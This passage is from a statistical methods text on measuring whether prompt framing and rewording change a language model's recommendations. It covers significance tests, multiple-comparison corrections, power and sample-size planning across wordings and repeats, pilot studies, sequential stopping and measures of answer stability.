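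A small p-value is evidence that the altered prompt changed the answers in some way the similarity score can detect, but not that the recommendation changed. Answers to the good-news prompt may well repeat "no serious fault in 80%" and answers to the bad-news prompt "a serious fault in 20%". That difference in wording could be enough for a significant result even if every answer recommended the delay. Like BERTScore, the measure also cannot show whether advice moved towards delay or towards release. Rauba and colleagues warn that a large p-value means only that the test found no shift under the chosen score, not that the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

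The size of the measure is also hard to interpret. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and a role in front of a healthcare question. For GPT-4, the differences for "doctor" (0.22) and "child" (0.27) were not significant, while those for "NeurIPS reviewer" (0.28), a reviewer for a machine-learning conference, and "comedian" (0.32) were. Random variation alone evidently produces values well above zero, so 0.22 does not show that the answers shifted by 22 points, or that they shifted at all. The p-values and sizes also depended on the model that converted the text into numbers, and longer prompts made changes harder to detect.

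DBPA compares two exact prompts, so in a framing test it has the same weakness as the pooled test. A significant difference between one good-news text and one bad-news text could come from something in the wording other than the frame. A tester can adapt the method by collecting answers to all ten wordings and shuffling the wordings between the two frames, keeping the 20 answers to each wording together. The similarity scores should then compare only answers to different wordings, because answers to an identical text are naturally more alike and would raise the scores within a frame.

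In a second experiment, on advice about heart disease, Rauba and colleagues made some changes that should not affect the advice, such as a different patient name, and others that should, such as a different cholesterol level. They counted how often the test detected each kind. A tester can make a similar check for the delay question by running DBPA on pairs of wordings within the good-news frame and on pairs that cross the two frames. If it detects a difference about as often in both, the results give no reason to think the frame changed the advice.

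### Many models and many scenarios

A study that tests several models on several scenarios produces many p-values, and some will be small by chance. If framing has no effect in any of 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rauba and colleagues tested eight role instructions on nine models, 72 comparisons in all, and marked 18 as significant at the 5% level. If no role had any effect, we would expect three or four by chance. So some of the 18 are probably real, but we can't tell which ones from the p-values.

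The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%. With 72 tests, the threshold is about 0.0007. Two of the 18 results have p-values below 0.001, so at most two would pass. Rauba and colleagues recommend the correction as a default when a tester tries many changes to a prompt, and suggest collecting more answers to make up for the stricter threshold.

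The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. Suppose a tester asks five models the delay question and finds p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30. The tester compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The tester then finds the largest p-value below its own threshold and counts it and every smaller one as significant. Here the first four pass, but only the first would pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey of which models respond to framing, where one false alarm among several findings does little harm. Bonferroni is better if a single positive result would lead to a serious accusation against one company.

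*Dunnett's test* is more suitable when every comparison involves the same baseline, because it accounts for the shared baseline. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used it to compare several models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found no evidence of a difference for four of them. Showing that those four are as good as Gemini would take an equivalence test. In a framing study, Dunnett's test would suit comparing several frames with one neutral description.

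Running fewer tests also helps. Instead of one test per scenario, a mixed-effects model with a random effect for scenario gives one estimate of the average framing effect for each AI model. The tester can name these main tests in advance, correct for their number and label all other analyses as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* did this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and reported uncorrected p-values for its secondary analyses.

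These corrections do not allow for the choice of wordings, so each p-value should come from a test that does.

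## Choosing how many wordings and how many answers

The delay data could not show whether framing changed the advice, and a tester could have predicted this before collecting any answers. With ten wordings that vary this much, a test will miss a real 15-point effect about four times in five. How many wordings and answers a test needs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on how much the advice varies between answers and between wordings.

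### Statistical power

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate.

A test with low power misses real effects and exaggerates the ones it finds. With the ten delay wordings, the observed gap must be at least about 30 points to be significant on the t-test. So if the true effect is 15 points, nearly every significant result will be at least double the true effect.

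For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors wide. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and a random estimate falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time. Setting the gap between two rates, p1 and p2, equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of answers gives

answers per frame = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

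where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding.

| Rates in the two frames | Gap | Answers needed per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 points | 91 |
| 55% and 70% | 15 points | 160 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 432 |

Halving the gap you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of answers you need. Gaps are easier to detect near 0% or 100%, where answers vary less. Detecting a gap between 50% and 55% would take 1,562 answers per frame, compared with 432 for a gap between 5% and 10%.

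*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares how readily models flatter users through an app and through a developer connection. Its sample-size calculation showed that detecting a difference between 50% and 57% would take 796 observations per condition. The paper treats this figure as a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that every observation is independent and the study included repeated answers to the same prompts.

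The table makes the same assumption. Its numbers are right if wording doesn't affect the answers or if every answer comes from a different wording. A tester who collects 160 answers per frame by asking five wordings 32 times each will still miss most 15-point effects.

### Wording variance and sampling variance

Suppose the tester writes k wordings in each frame and collects n answers to each. Each wording has a true recommendation rate p, and the variance of p among the wordings in a frame is W, the *wording variance*. Estimating p from n answers adds S/n to the variance of the estimated rates, where S, the *sampling variance*, is the average of p(1 − p) over the wordings.

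An estimated rate for one wording therefore has variance W + S/n. Averaging k wordings divides this by k. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so their variances add:

variance of the gap = 2 × [W/k + S/(kn)]

Adding wordings shrinks both terms, while adding answers per wording shrinks only the second. The formula should include W whenever the conclusion is about the frames in general.

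We can estimate both S and W from the delay data. Two answers to the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so S is half the same-prompt disagreement rate of 41%, or about 0.206. W is the observed variance within a frame, 0.041, minus the sampling noise, 0.206 / 20, which gives about 0.031.

The smallest gap a test can detect with 80% power is 2.80 times the square root of the gap's variance. The table shows this minimum under several designs for the delay question.

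| Wordings per frame | Answers per wording | Answers per frame | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 36 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 28 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 24 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 19 points |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 31 points |

The first four designs use the same number of answers, but spreading them over more wordings nearly halves the smallest detectable gap. Five wordings with unlimited answers do worse than 20 wordings with five answers each.

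To detect a 15-point gap, the tester needs about 51 wordings per frame with five answers each, or 255 answers per frame. With fewer than 22 wordings per frame, no number of answers is enough.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) leaves out the wording term. In its example, increasing the number of answers from 100 to 1,000 raises the power from about 52% to more than 99.9%. This gain applies to a comparison of two exact prompts. In the delay test, collecting ten times as many answers to the same five wordings would lower the smallest detectable gap only from 36 points to 32. For this reason, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts.

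The formula also slightly understates the gap needed in small tests because it uses the normal curve. With five wordings per frame, a t-test needs a gap of about 41 points rather than 36. For this reason, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with only 12 independent groups, used simulation instead of a formula to find its power. A tester can do the same for the delay question by drawing random wording rates with variance W, adding the assumed framing effect, drawing n answers to each wording, and running the planned test. The share of significant results over 1,000 repetitions is the power. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, includes both the formula and a simulation for data that are not independent.

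Shared templates reduce the number of wordings needed. If the rates for the two versions of a template have a correlation of r, W in the formula becomes W × (1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 15-point gap takes about 40 templates instead of 51, with five answers per version.

### How much repetition can buy

The ratio of S to W determines how much a tester gains from repeating the same prompts. Going from one answer per wording to n answers removes this share of the variance:

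share removed = S / (S + W) × (1 − 1/n)

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this ratio on programming problems, which play the same role as wordings. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems, with two prompts and five runs each. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repeating a problem added little information. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

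*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an invented test in which the probability of a right answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, which makes S twice W. The ratio of S to W is even higher for the delay question, because the model is undecided on most wordings.

| Case | S divided by W | Variance removed by 2 answers | By 5 | By 20 | By unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
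| Zhou and colleagues' median model | 0.34 | 13% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Miller's invented test | 2 | 33% | 53% | 63% | 67% |
| Delay question | 6.6 | 43% | 70% | 83% | 87% |

Repetition therefore helps much more with the delay question than with the programming problems, but most of the gain comes from the first few answers. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and note that their ratio would probably be higher at the temperatures many other tests use.

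Lowering the temperature reduces S without any extra calls, but Miller advises against it because the variance can move into W, which repetition can't reduce. In the invented test, S falls to zero at temperature zero but W triples. If the model answers the delay question in one word and the observed shares are its exact rates, temperature zero raises W from about 0.04 to 0.25, and the smallest gap that five wordings per frame can detect grows from 36 points to 89.

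Messing compared designs for a 141-item safety benchmark in which one model judges another's answers. The basic design used one judge, one prompt and no repeats. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats of everything cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the basic design. On the MMLU knowledge test, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on new questions and then new prompts.

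As in the pooled test of the delay data, more data from a single setup can make the reported uncertainty less reliable. Messing simulated chatbot comparisons that used one judge and one prompt, and calculated ordinary 95% intervals. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that one setup.

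Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar floor in benchmarks where a model scores answers from 0 to 5. Different judging models favour different systems, and adding questions cannot average this out if there is only one judge. On MT-Bench, going from 30 questions to 80 lowered the smallest detectable difference only from 0.63 points to 0.54. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered from published papers were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17 points.

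Anand's threshold of 0.54 points is 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. A true difference must be 2.80 standard errors, or about 0.77 points, to be detected 80% of the time. Anand's panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one, though, which raises both figures. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, their disagreement about systems nearly disappeared. The scoring method can therefore matter more than the number of questions. A tester of advice may also reduce the variance by asking for a clearer kind of answer, as long as it still resembles what users read.

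### Balancing the cost of wordings and answers

If new wordings take no work to produce, the best design has one answer per wording. In Anand's calculations, which include only the cost of calls to the model, a single run per wording was best at every budget. But people have to write and check wordings, so adding a wording usually takes more work than collecting another answer.

Let cw be the cost of one wording and ca the cost of one answer. A design with k wordings and n answers to each costs k × (cw + n × ca) per frame. For a fixed budget, the variance of the gap is smallest when

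n = square root of [(cw / ca) × (S / W)]

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for programming problems. The optimal number of answers rises with the resources each wording requires and with sampling noise.

Suppose one wording uses as much of the budget as ten answers. For the delay question, the best number of answers per wording, n, is the square root of 10 × 6.6, or about 8. A budget worth 600 answers per frame then covers 33 wordings with eight answers each, enough to detect a gap of 16 points. With 20 answers each, it covers 20 wordings and can detect 18 points. With one answer each, it covers 54 wordings but can detect only 26 points. So collecting somewhat too many answers per wording raises the smallest detectable gap only slightly, but collecting only one raises it a lot when each wording uses much of the budget.

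Zhou and colleagues also found that the exact number of runs per problem matters little. Five runs would be optimal if a problem cost 73 to 88 times as much as a run. If problems were ten times more expensive than that, using five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3%, and if they were ten times cheaper, by 9%.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking models which brands they recommend, gives an average cost of half a cent per call. At that price, if checking a wording costs a dollar, the rule gives about 36 answers per wording. Detecting a 15-point gap would then take 26 wordings, costing about $31 per frame. The design with 51 wordings and five answers each uses far fewer answers but costs about $52. Long answers from a reasoning model cost more, so the best design for them has fewer answers per wording and more wordings.

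### Estimating the variances with a pilot

The tester needs W and S to choose a design, and can estimate them from a *pilot*, a small trial run. Each wording needs at least two answers, because one answer per wording can't separate the two variances. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how scores change when prompts change, ran each prompt once and therefore reports its figure for prompt variance as an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs.

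The pilot should use the same settings as the main test. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models survey questions about values, using ten repeats of one prompt and 30 reworded prompts. For the open models, they measured the repeats at a temperature of 1 and the rewordings at 0, so the two variances describe different settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical answers on every repeat, but they caution that its true noise is probably higher. Stored answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In Anand's study, an intermediate service at first returned exact saved copies for 99.8% of repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

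The variances also depend on what the tester measures. In the plastic-bottle test by Haase and colleagues, repeats explained far more of the variation in the number of ideas than prompts did, but for the originality of the same ideas, prompts explained 36% of the variation and repeats 11%. A pilot that measures the length of the advice is therefore a poor guide to how many wordings a test of the recommendation needs.

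One faulty wording can account for most of the prompt's measured effect. On MMLU, Messing found that the prompt explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score across four variants. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before the model chose an option. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Messing excluded that variant because it changed the task. A tester should look for similar faults before concluding that a model is sensitive to wording.

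#### How far to trust the pilot

A pilot with a few wordings gives only a rough estimate of W. In the delay data, ten wordings produced the estimate of 0.031, but values from about 0.01 to 0.14 are also plausible if the wording rates follow a bell curve. With five answers per wording, detecting a 15-point gap could then take anywhere from about 35 to 130 wordings per frame. A cautious tester plans for a W above the estimate, or runs a pilot with more wordings and fewer answers to each.

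The first version of Żatuchin's protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin withdrew these numbers in a correction because they were based on synthetic data that had replaced the real answers in the analysis. The corrected version recommends starting with a pilot of about ten runs and using its variances to calculate how many runs are needed.

That calculation gives the number of runs needed to tell prompts apart reliably. For 250 different questions, the result was one or two. For five versions of a single question about gifts, the estimate was 56, with an interval from 19 to infinity. Those five versions produced such similar numbers of brands that the data could not show whether they differed at all.

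Żatuchin then tested the method on three sets of answers that other teams had collected. Ten runs were enough to predict the reliability of larger samples within the planned tolerance in 37 of 39 cases, and the other two narrowly missed it. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the protocol, but the test used other teams' data and a plan fixed in advance.

Detecting an effect usually takes more runs than telling prompts apart. Żatuchin simulated tests with one prompt in each of two conditions and measured the effect as the probability that an answer from one condition scores higher than an answer from the other, minus the reverse probability. For a yes-or-no recommendation, this is the difference between the two conditions' rates of "yes" answers. With five runs per condition, a test had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a difference of 0.474, or about 47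 percentage points. Reaching an 80% chance took 15 to 25 runs, and even then the result would apply only to those two prompts.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose the number of wordings without variance formulas. The tester collects results for 100 rewordings from a reference model, then draws many random subsets of each smaller size and checks how far their average and variance fall from those of the full 100. The tester then uses the smallest size that usually stays within a chosen error, such as one percentage point with 90% confidence. The required number differed between models and between benchmarks. A small Llama model needed at least as many rewordings as a larger one, so a cheap model may work as the reference model.

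The recipe treats the 100 rewordings as if they were all possible wordings, so it can never recommend more than 100. This limit matters less for an average over hundreds of questions than for a single question. On the delay question, estimating one frame's rate within one point with 90% confidence would take about 840 wordings, even with unlimited answers to each, while estimating it within five points would take about 34.

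The tester should set the target gap at the smallest difference that would matter to a regulator, not at the gap found in a pilot. The delay data put the framing effect anywhere from −15 to +45 points, so the observed 15 is too uncertain to plan a new test around. A new model also needs a new pilot, because variances can change with the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that estimates from one combination of model, prompt and settings may be a poor guide to another.

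A pilot used to plan the size of the full study also has to be measured in separate tasks, not pairs of results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, planned its size by counting 42 pairs. In the full study, a change of wording moved one model's success rate by 27.6 points, but for that model the test could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more. The researchers conclude that the data can neither show nor rule out an effect of that size.

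### Proving that advice is stable

Showing that framing makes no important difference takes more answers than detecting an effect of the same size as the margin. An equivalence test consists of two checks, and even if the true gap is exactly zero, an 80% chance of passing both requires a 90% chance of passing each. For two rates near p and a margin m, the number of answers is

answers per frame = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

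With rates near 50% and a margin of 10 points, showing that the gap between frames is within the margin takes about 430 answers per frame, compared with 385 to detect a gap between 50% and 60%. The stricter version, which requires the 95% interval to fit inside the margin, takes about 525. If the true gap is 3 points instead of zero, the ordinary version takes about 630, because the estimate tends to fall closer to one edge of the margin.

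These figures still leave out wording variance. With the variances from the delay data and five answers per wording, the test needs about 124 wordings per frame, or 620 answers. Fewer than 54 wordings would not be enough even with unlimited answers. So a company that asks five wordings a thousand times each cannot show that framing doesn't change its model's advice on such a question.

A simpler check is to repeat the same prompt 20 times and see whether the recommendation changes. Let c be the *change rate*, the probability that an answer departs from the usual recommendation. The probability of no changes in 20 answers is (1 − c)²⁰, which falls to 5% when c is about 14%. Seeing no changes therefore rules out a change rate above about 14% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 10%, which would produce no changes in 12% of such checks. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same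 confidence takes 59 answers with no changes, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. These limits apply only to the exact prompt that the tester repeated.

### When to stop collecting answers

Testers can easily ask a model for more answers, so they may check the p-value as they go and stop once it falls below 0.05. This makes false alarms more common, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to look significant. If framing has no effect and a tester checks after every 20 answers per frame, up to 100, the probability of at least one significant result is about 14% instead of 5%. With 20 equally spaced checks, it is about 25%. Stopping this way also makes the estimated gap too large on average, because the tester stops when chance has pushed it up.

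*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends *group sequential testing*, which medical trials also use. The tester fixes the number of checks in advance and applies a stricter threshold at each than a single test would need. With five checks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The method assumes independent observations, so each new batch in a framing test should contain new wordings in both frames. More answers to the old wordings would not make the later checks valid for the frames in general.

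The tester can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Arviv and colleagues applied this rule to results for 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when the interval reached 2.5 points on either side saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark. For the delay question, the tester might keep adding wordings until the interval for the gap extends no more than 10 points on either side. A large gap and a small one would then need about the same number of wordings, so the rule does not favour finding an effect.

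*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) builds a similar rule on Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior estimate and, in principle, gives the same conclusion regardless of why the tester stopped. The method still fails if the model changes during the test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, adds that Bayesian hypothesis tests are unaffected by the stopping rule only under certain conditions.

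Other methods allow any number of checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes *e-values*, which work like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis of no effect. If there is no effect, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. A tester can therefore check after every batch and declare an effect when the winnings reach that level, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

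## Reporting how stable a recommendation is

A tester can accurately summarize the delay data in several ways that leave very different impressions. Two answers from different frames disagree 48% of the time. The recommendation rates in the two frames are 15 points apart, and the rates for single wordings are up to 65 points apart. Yet most answers in each frame recommend the delay. The tester therefore has to know what each measure leaves out before choosing which ones to report.

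### Disagreement at three levels

Answers to the same prompt disagree 41% of the time. The tester can count disagreements in the same way between answers to different wordings of one frame, and between answers from different frames. For example, 5 of 20 answers to the first good-news wording recommend the delay, and 14 of 20 answers to the second do. Pairing each answer to the first wording with each answer to the second gives 400 pairs, and 5 × 6 + 15 × 14 = 240 of them, or 60%, disagree. The average disagreement over all pairs of wordings within a frame is 47%.

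| The two answers come from | Formula | Delay data | Added by this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 2S | 41.2% | |
| Different wordings of the same frame | 2S + 2W | 47.4% | 6.2 points |
| Different frames | 2S + 2W + d² | 48.0% | 0.6 points |

S is the sampling variance and W the wording variance, as in the sample-size formula, and d is the framing effect. The formulas follow from the chance that two answers disagree when their prompts have recommendation rates p and q:

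p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the squared difference between the rates comes from changing the prompt. The rest is sampling noise, which would remain even if the two prompts were identical.

Of the 48% disagreement between answers from different frames, 41 points would appear if the tester repeated a prompt, and another 6 come from rewording within a frame. The 48% therefore doesn't mean that reframing the question changes the advice about half the time. A different model might never recommend delay after good news and recommend it in 48% of answers after bad news. Its answers from different frames would also disagree 48% of the time, but its same-prompt disagreement would be 25% and its framing effect 48 points. The tester should report disagreement at all three levels (same prompt, reworded prompt and different frame) and describe the effect of a change by how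 far disagreement rises above the baseline.

A small excess in disagreement does not prove that the framing effect is small, because the formula squares the effect. An effect of 15 points adds only about 2 points of disagreement, and an effect of 10 points adds 1. The excess in the delay data is even smaller, at 0.6 points, because the calculation removes the part of the gap that differences between wordings would produce by chance. In a small test the excess can be negative. Users can judge from the disagreement rate how far to rely on one answer, but it is a poor way to detect a framing effect and doesn't show which way the framing moved the advice.

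### The gap and its interval

The 15-point gap has a 95% interval of −15 to +45 points, calculated from the ten wording rates. The tester has to say which sources of variation this interval covers, because an interval covering only the variation between answers to these ten texts would run from about 2 to 28 points and exclude zero. Messing found a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also include variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, all 16 pairs overlap. Messing advises treating an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

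The gap also doesn't show the starting level, so the report should give both rates. A model that goes from 5% to 20% has the same 15-point gap as one that goes from 55% to 70%, but after good news, users of the first model would nearly always hear the same advice, while users of the second would not.

### The range across wordings

The range is the highest rate for any wording minus the lowest. In the delay data the rates run from 25% to 90%, so the range is 65 percentage points. It is easy to understand and shows how much one person's choice of words could matter.

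The range grows with the number of wordings tested, because a new wording can widen it but never narrow it. If observed rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected range is about 23 points with two wordings, 47 with five and 62 with ten. A company that tests three wordings will usually report a smaller range than a critic who tests thirty, even if they test the same model.

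Sampling noise widens the range too. If every wording had a true rate of 62.5%, ten wordings with 20 answers each would still show an average range of about 33 points. The standard deviation between wordings, after subtracting sampling noise, avoids both problems. For the delay data, it is 18 points within a frame. A tester who reports the range should also give the number of wordings and answers.

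### Whether the majority recommendation changes

The tester can also check whether the most common recommendation differs between frames. For the delay question, most answers recommend the delay after both good news (55%) and bad news (70%). This may be the result that matters to an organisation that asks the model many times and follows the majority.

The measure is unstable when a rate is close to 50%. If the true average rate under good news is 55%, a new test with five new wordings would find a majority against the delay about 30% of the time. If a single wording has a true rate of 55%, a test with 20 answers would find a majority against the delay 25% of the time and a tie another 16% of the time. Like a test at temperature zero, the measure shows only which side of 50% each rate is on.

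Taking the majority answer makes results look more stable than the individual answers are. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, had two models classify questions by the type of answer they called for, using 20 prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. Taking the majority label across ten prompts cut the standard deviation of the agreement measure by 90% and raised average accuracy by about 9%. This helps someone labelling a dataset, but a person who asks for advice once, in their own words, gets a single answer, not a majority.

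### Splitting the uncertainty into parts

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. For a recommendation rate p,

entropy = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

The tester calculates entropy at three levels. All 200 answers together have a rate of 62.5% and an entropy of 0.954 bits. Calculating entropy separately for each frame and averaging gives 0.937 bits, and doing the same for the ten wordings gives 0.830 bits. The drops between these figures measure how much knowing the frame, and then the wording, reduces uncertainty about the answer.

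| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a prompt | average over ten wordings | 0.830 | 87% |
| Between wordings of a frame | 0.937 − 0.830 | 0.107 | 11% |
| Between frames | 0.954 − 0.937 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Total | entropy of all answers | 0.954 | 100% |

The split works with any number of categories, so "no clear recommendation" can be one of them. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a "prompt sensitivity ratio" as the share of a model's uncertainty that comes from paraphrasing. The equivalent figure for the delay data, counting wordings and frames together, is 13%. Cox and colleagues prefer to calculate the ratio from numerical representations of the answers' meaning, because entropy treats two nearly identical answers in different categories as completely different.

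The share of the uncertainty that framing accounts for depends on the rates themselves as well as the gap between them. When two frames' rates differ by 15 points, framing accounts for about 2% of the uncertainty if the rates are 42.5% and 57.5%, but about 21% if they are 0% and 15%.

The parts add up to the total only if they are calculated from the same answers. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measure them separately. They collect one answer to each of five paraphrases, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then collect repeated answers to one prompt under several settings. They warn that the resulting scores are meant for diagnosis and are not shares of one total. The two approaches give very different results for the delay data. At temperature zero, a model with these rates that answers in one word would recommend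 the delay for seven of the ten wordings, so the uncertainty due to phrasing and framing would be 0.88 bits, compared with 0.12 in the split above.

#### Why the smaller parts are too large

The estimated uncertainty between wordings and between frames is too high in small samples. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that these quantities can never be negative, so noise in the data produces a value above zero even when the true value is zero. If all ten wordings had the same true rate, their observed rates would still differ a little by chance, and the calculation would count those differences as uncertainty due to wording.

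*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives an approximate correction. With r prompts, s categories and n answers in total, and converting to bits, the excess is

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n × ln 2)

For ten wordings, two categories and 200 answers, this is 9 / (400 × 0.693), or about 0.03 bits. The two parts together therefore fall from about 0.12 to 0.09 bits, and the part within a prompt rises by about the same amount.

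This correction accounts only for noise in the answers, not for the choice of wordings, which also affects the part between frames. If framing had no effect and wordings varied as much as these do, that part would still average about 0.013 bits, so the observed 0.017 is very weak evidence of a framing effect.

The correction also fails when there are too few answers. With three answers per wording, the correction would be about 0.22 bits, more than the quantity it is meant to correct. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of simple neural networks, the average correction rose from 0.1 to 3.7 bits as the number of categories grew relative to the data, and some corrected values fell below zero. The uncorrected estimates meanwhile became more consistent from one run to the next, so checking their consistency would not have revealed the bias.

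### Agreement coefficients

Researchers who use language models to label texts have borrowed measures from studies of human coders. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, treat each run of a prompt, or each rewording of it, as a separate coder who labels the same texts. They then calculate Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

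Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), but it also works with many coders and missing labels. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that a negative value means systematic disagreement.

Barrie and colleagues calculate one stability score for repeats of an identical prompt and another for rewordings of it. They tested GPT-3.5 on 12 labelling tasks, with up to 500 texts in each. To score repeats, they ran the same prompt 30 times. To score rewordings, they used a paraphrasing program to write ten variants at each of 25 settings, from close paraphrases to garbled ones. Most tasks scored above 0.8 on repeats. Scores across rewordings generally fell as the paraphrases drifted from the original, and on some tasks they fell quickly even among close paraphrases.

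Many researchers treat a score of 0.8 as very good agreement. Barrie and colleagues don't recommend a cutoff, but they suggest looking for the reason when a score falls below 0.8, starting with whether the reworded prompt still means the same thing. A framing test should leave out rewordings that change the meaning.

Alpha cannot measure how stable the answers to the delay question are. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected from pooling the labels of all the texts. With only one question, the pool contains exactly the answers that produced the observed disagreement, so the two figures are equal and alpha is 0, even if 190 of 200 answers recommend the delay.

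With many questions, alpha depends heavily on how often each recommendation occurs. Suppose a tester asks 100 policy questions in two wordings each, and the advice matches on 90 of them. If the matches are 45 recommendations to act and 45 not to, and the mismatches are split evenly between the two directions, alpha is 0.80. If all 90 matches are recommendations to act, alpha is −0.05. Users would get matching advice equally often in both cases, so the tester should report the disagreement rate alongside alpha.

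Liu avoids this problem by measuring the share of matching labels between each pair of prompts and reporting the average and standard deviation. For the delay data, the average within a frame would be 53%, which is 100% minus the 47% disagreement. But Liu set the temperature to zero and did not compare the results with repeats of an identical prompt, so the measure has no baseline and some of the mismatches may not come from the wording.

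Low agreement may also mean that the question is hard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), six models changed their labels between prompts more often on texts that human coders disagreed about. A seventh, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, showed no significant difference. People disagree about whether to delay AI releases, so some instability on that question would be unsurprising.

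### Generalizability coefficients

A *generalizability coefficient* comes from educational testing, where it estimates how well a set of scores would hold up with different examiners or different questions:

G = variance between the things compared / (that variance + error variance)

If we compare the wordings of the delay question, G = W / (W + S/n), where n is the number of answers per wording. G is 0.13 with one answer per wording and 0.75 with 20. The higher figure means that 20 answers are enough to tell the wordings apart fairly well, not that the advice is steadier. This is possible only because the wording affects the advice.

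A coefficient therefore means little unless the reader knows what the tester compared. In Żatuchin's data on brand recommendations, G with five runs was 0.96 across the 250 questions. It was only 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across the five versions of the gift question, which produced similar numbers of brands.

A high G is desirable when a test compares many questions, but the tester can raise it by deciding that wording does not count as error. Suppose the variance is 0.06 between questions and 0.03 between wordings of a question, and the remaining noise is 0.01. With one wording per question, G is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 if the results should hold for other wordings. If the tester treats the wording as fixed, its variance is added to the numerator and G rises to 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025)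 describes this inflation in essay scoring, where reliability looks higher if the essay prompt stays fixed.

Measuring the stability of advice requires an *absolute* coefficient, which counts both errors that change the ranking of the questions and errors that shift all of them together. A *relative* coefficient counts only errors that change the ranking. If a wording makes the model recommend delay 20 percentage points more often on every question, the ranking stays the same, so a relative coefficient would not reflect the change.

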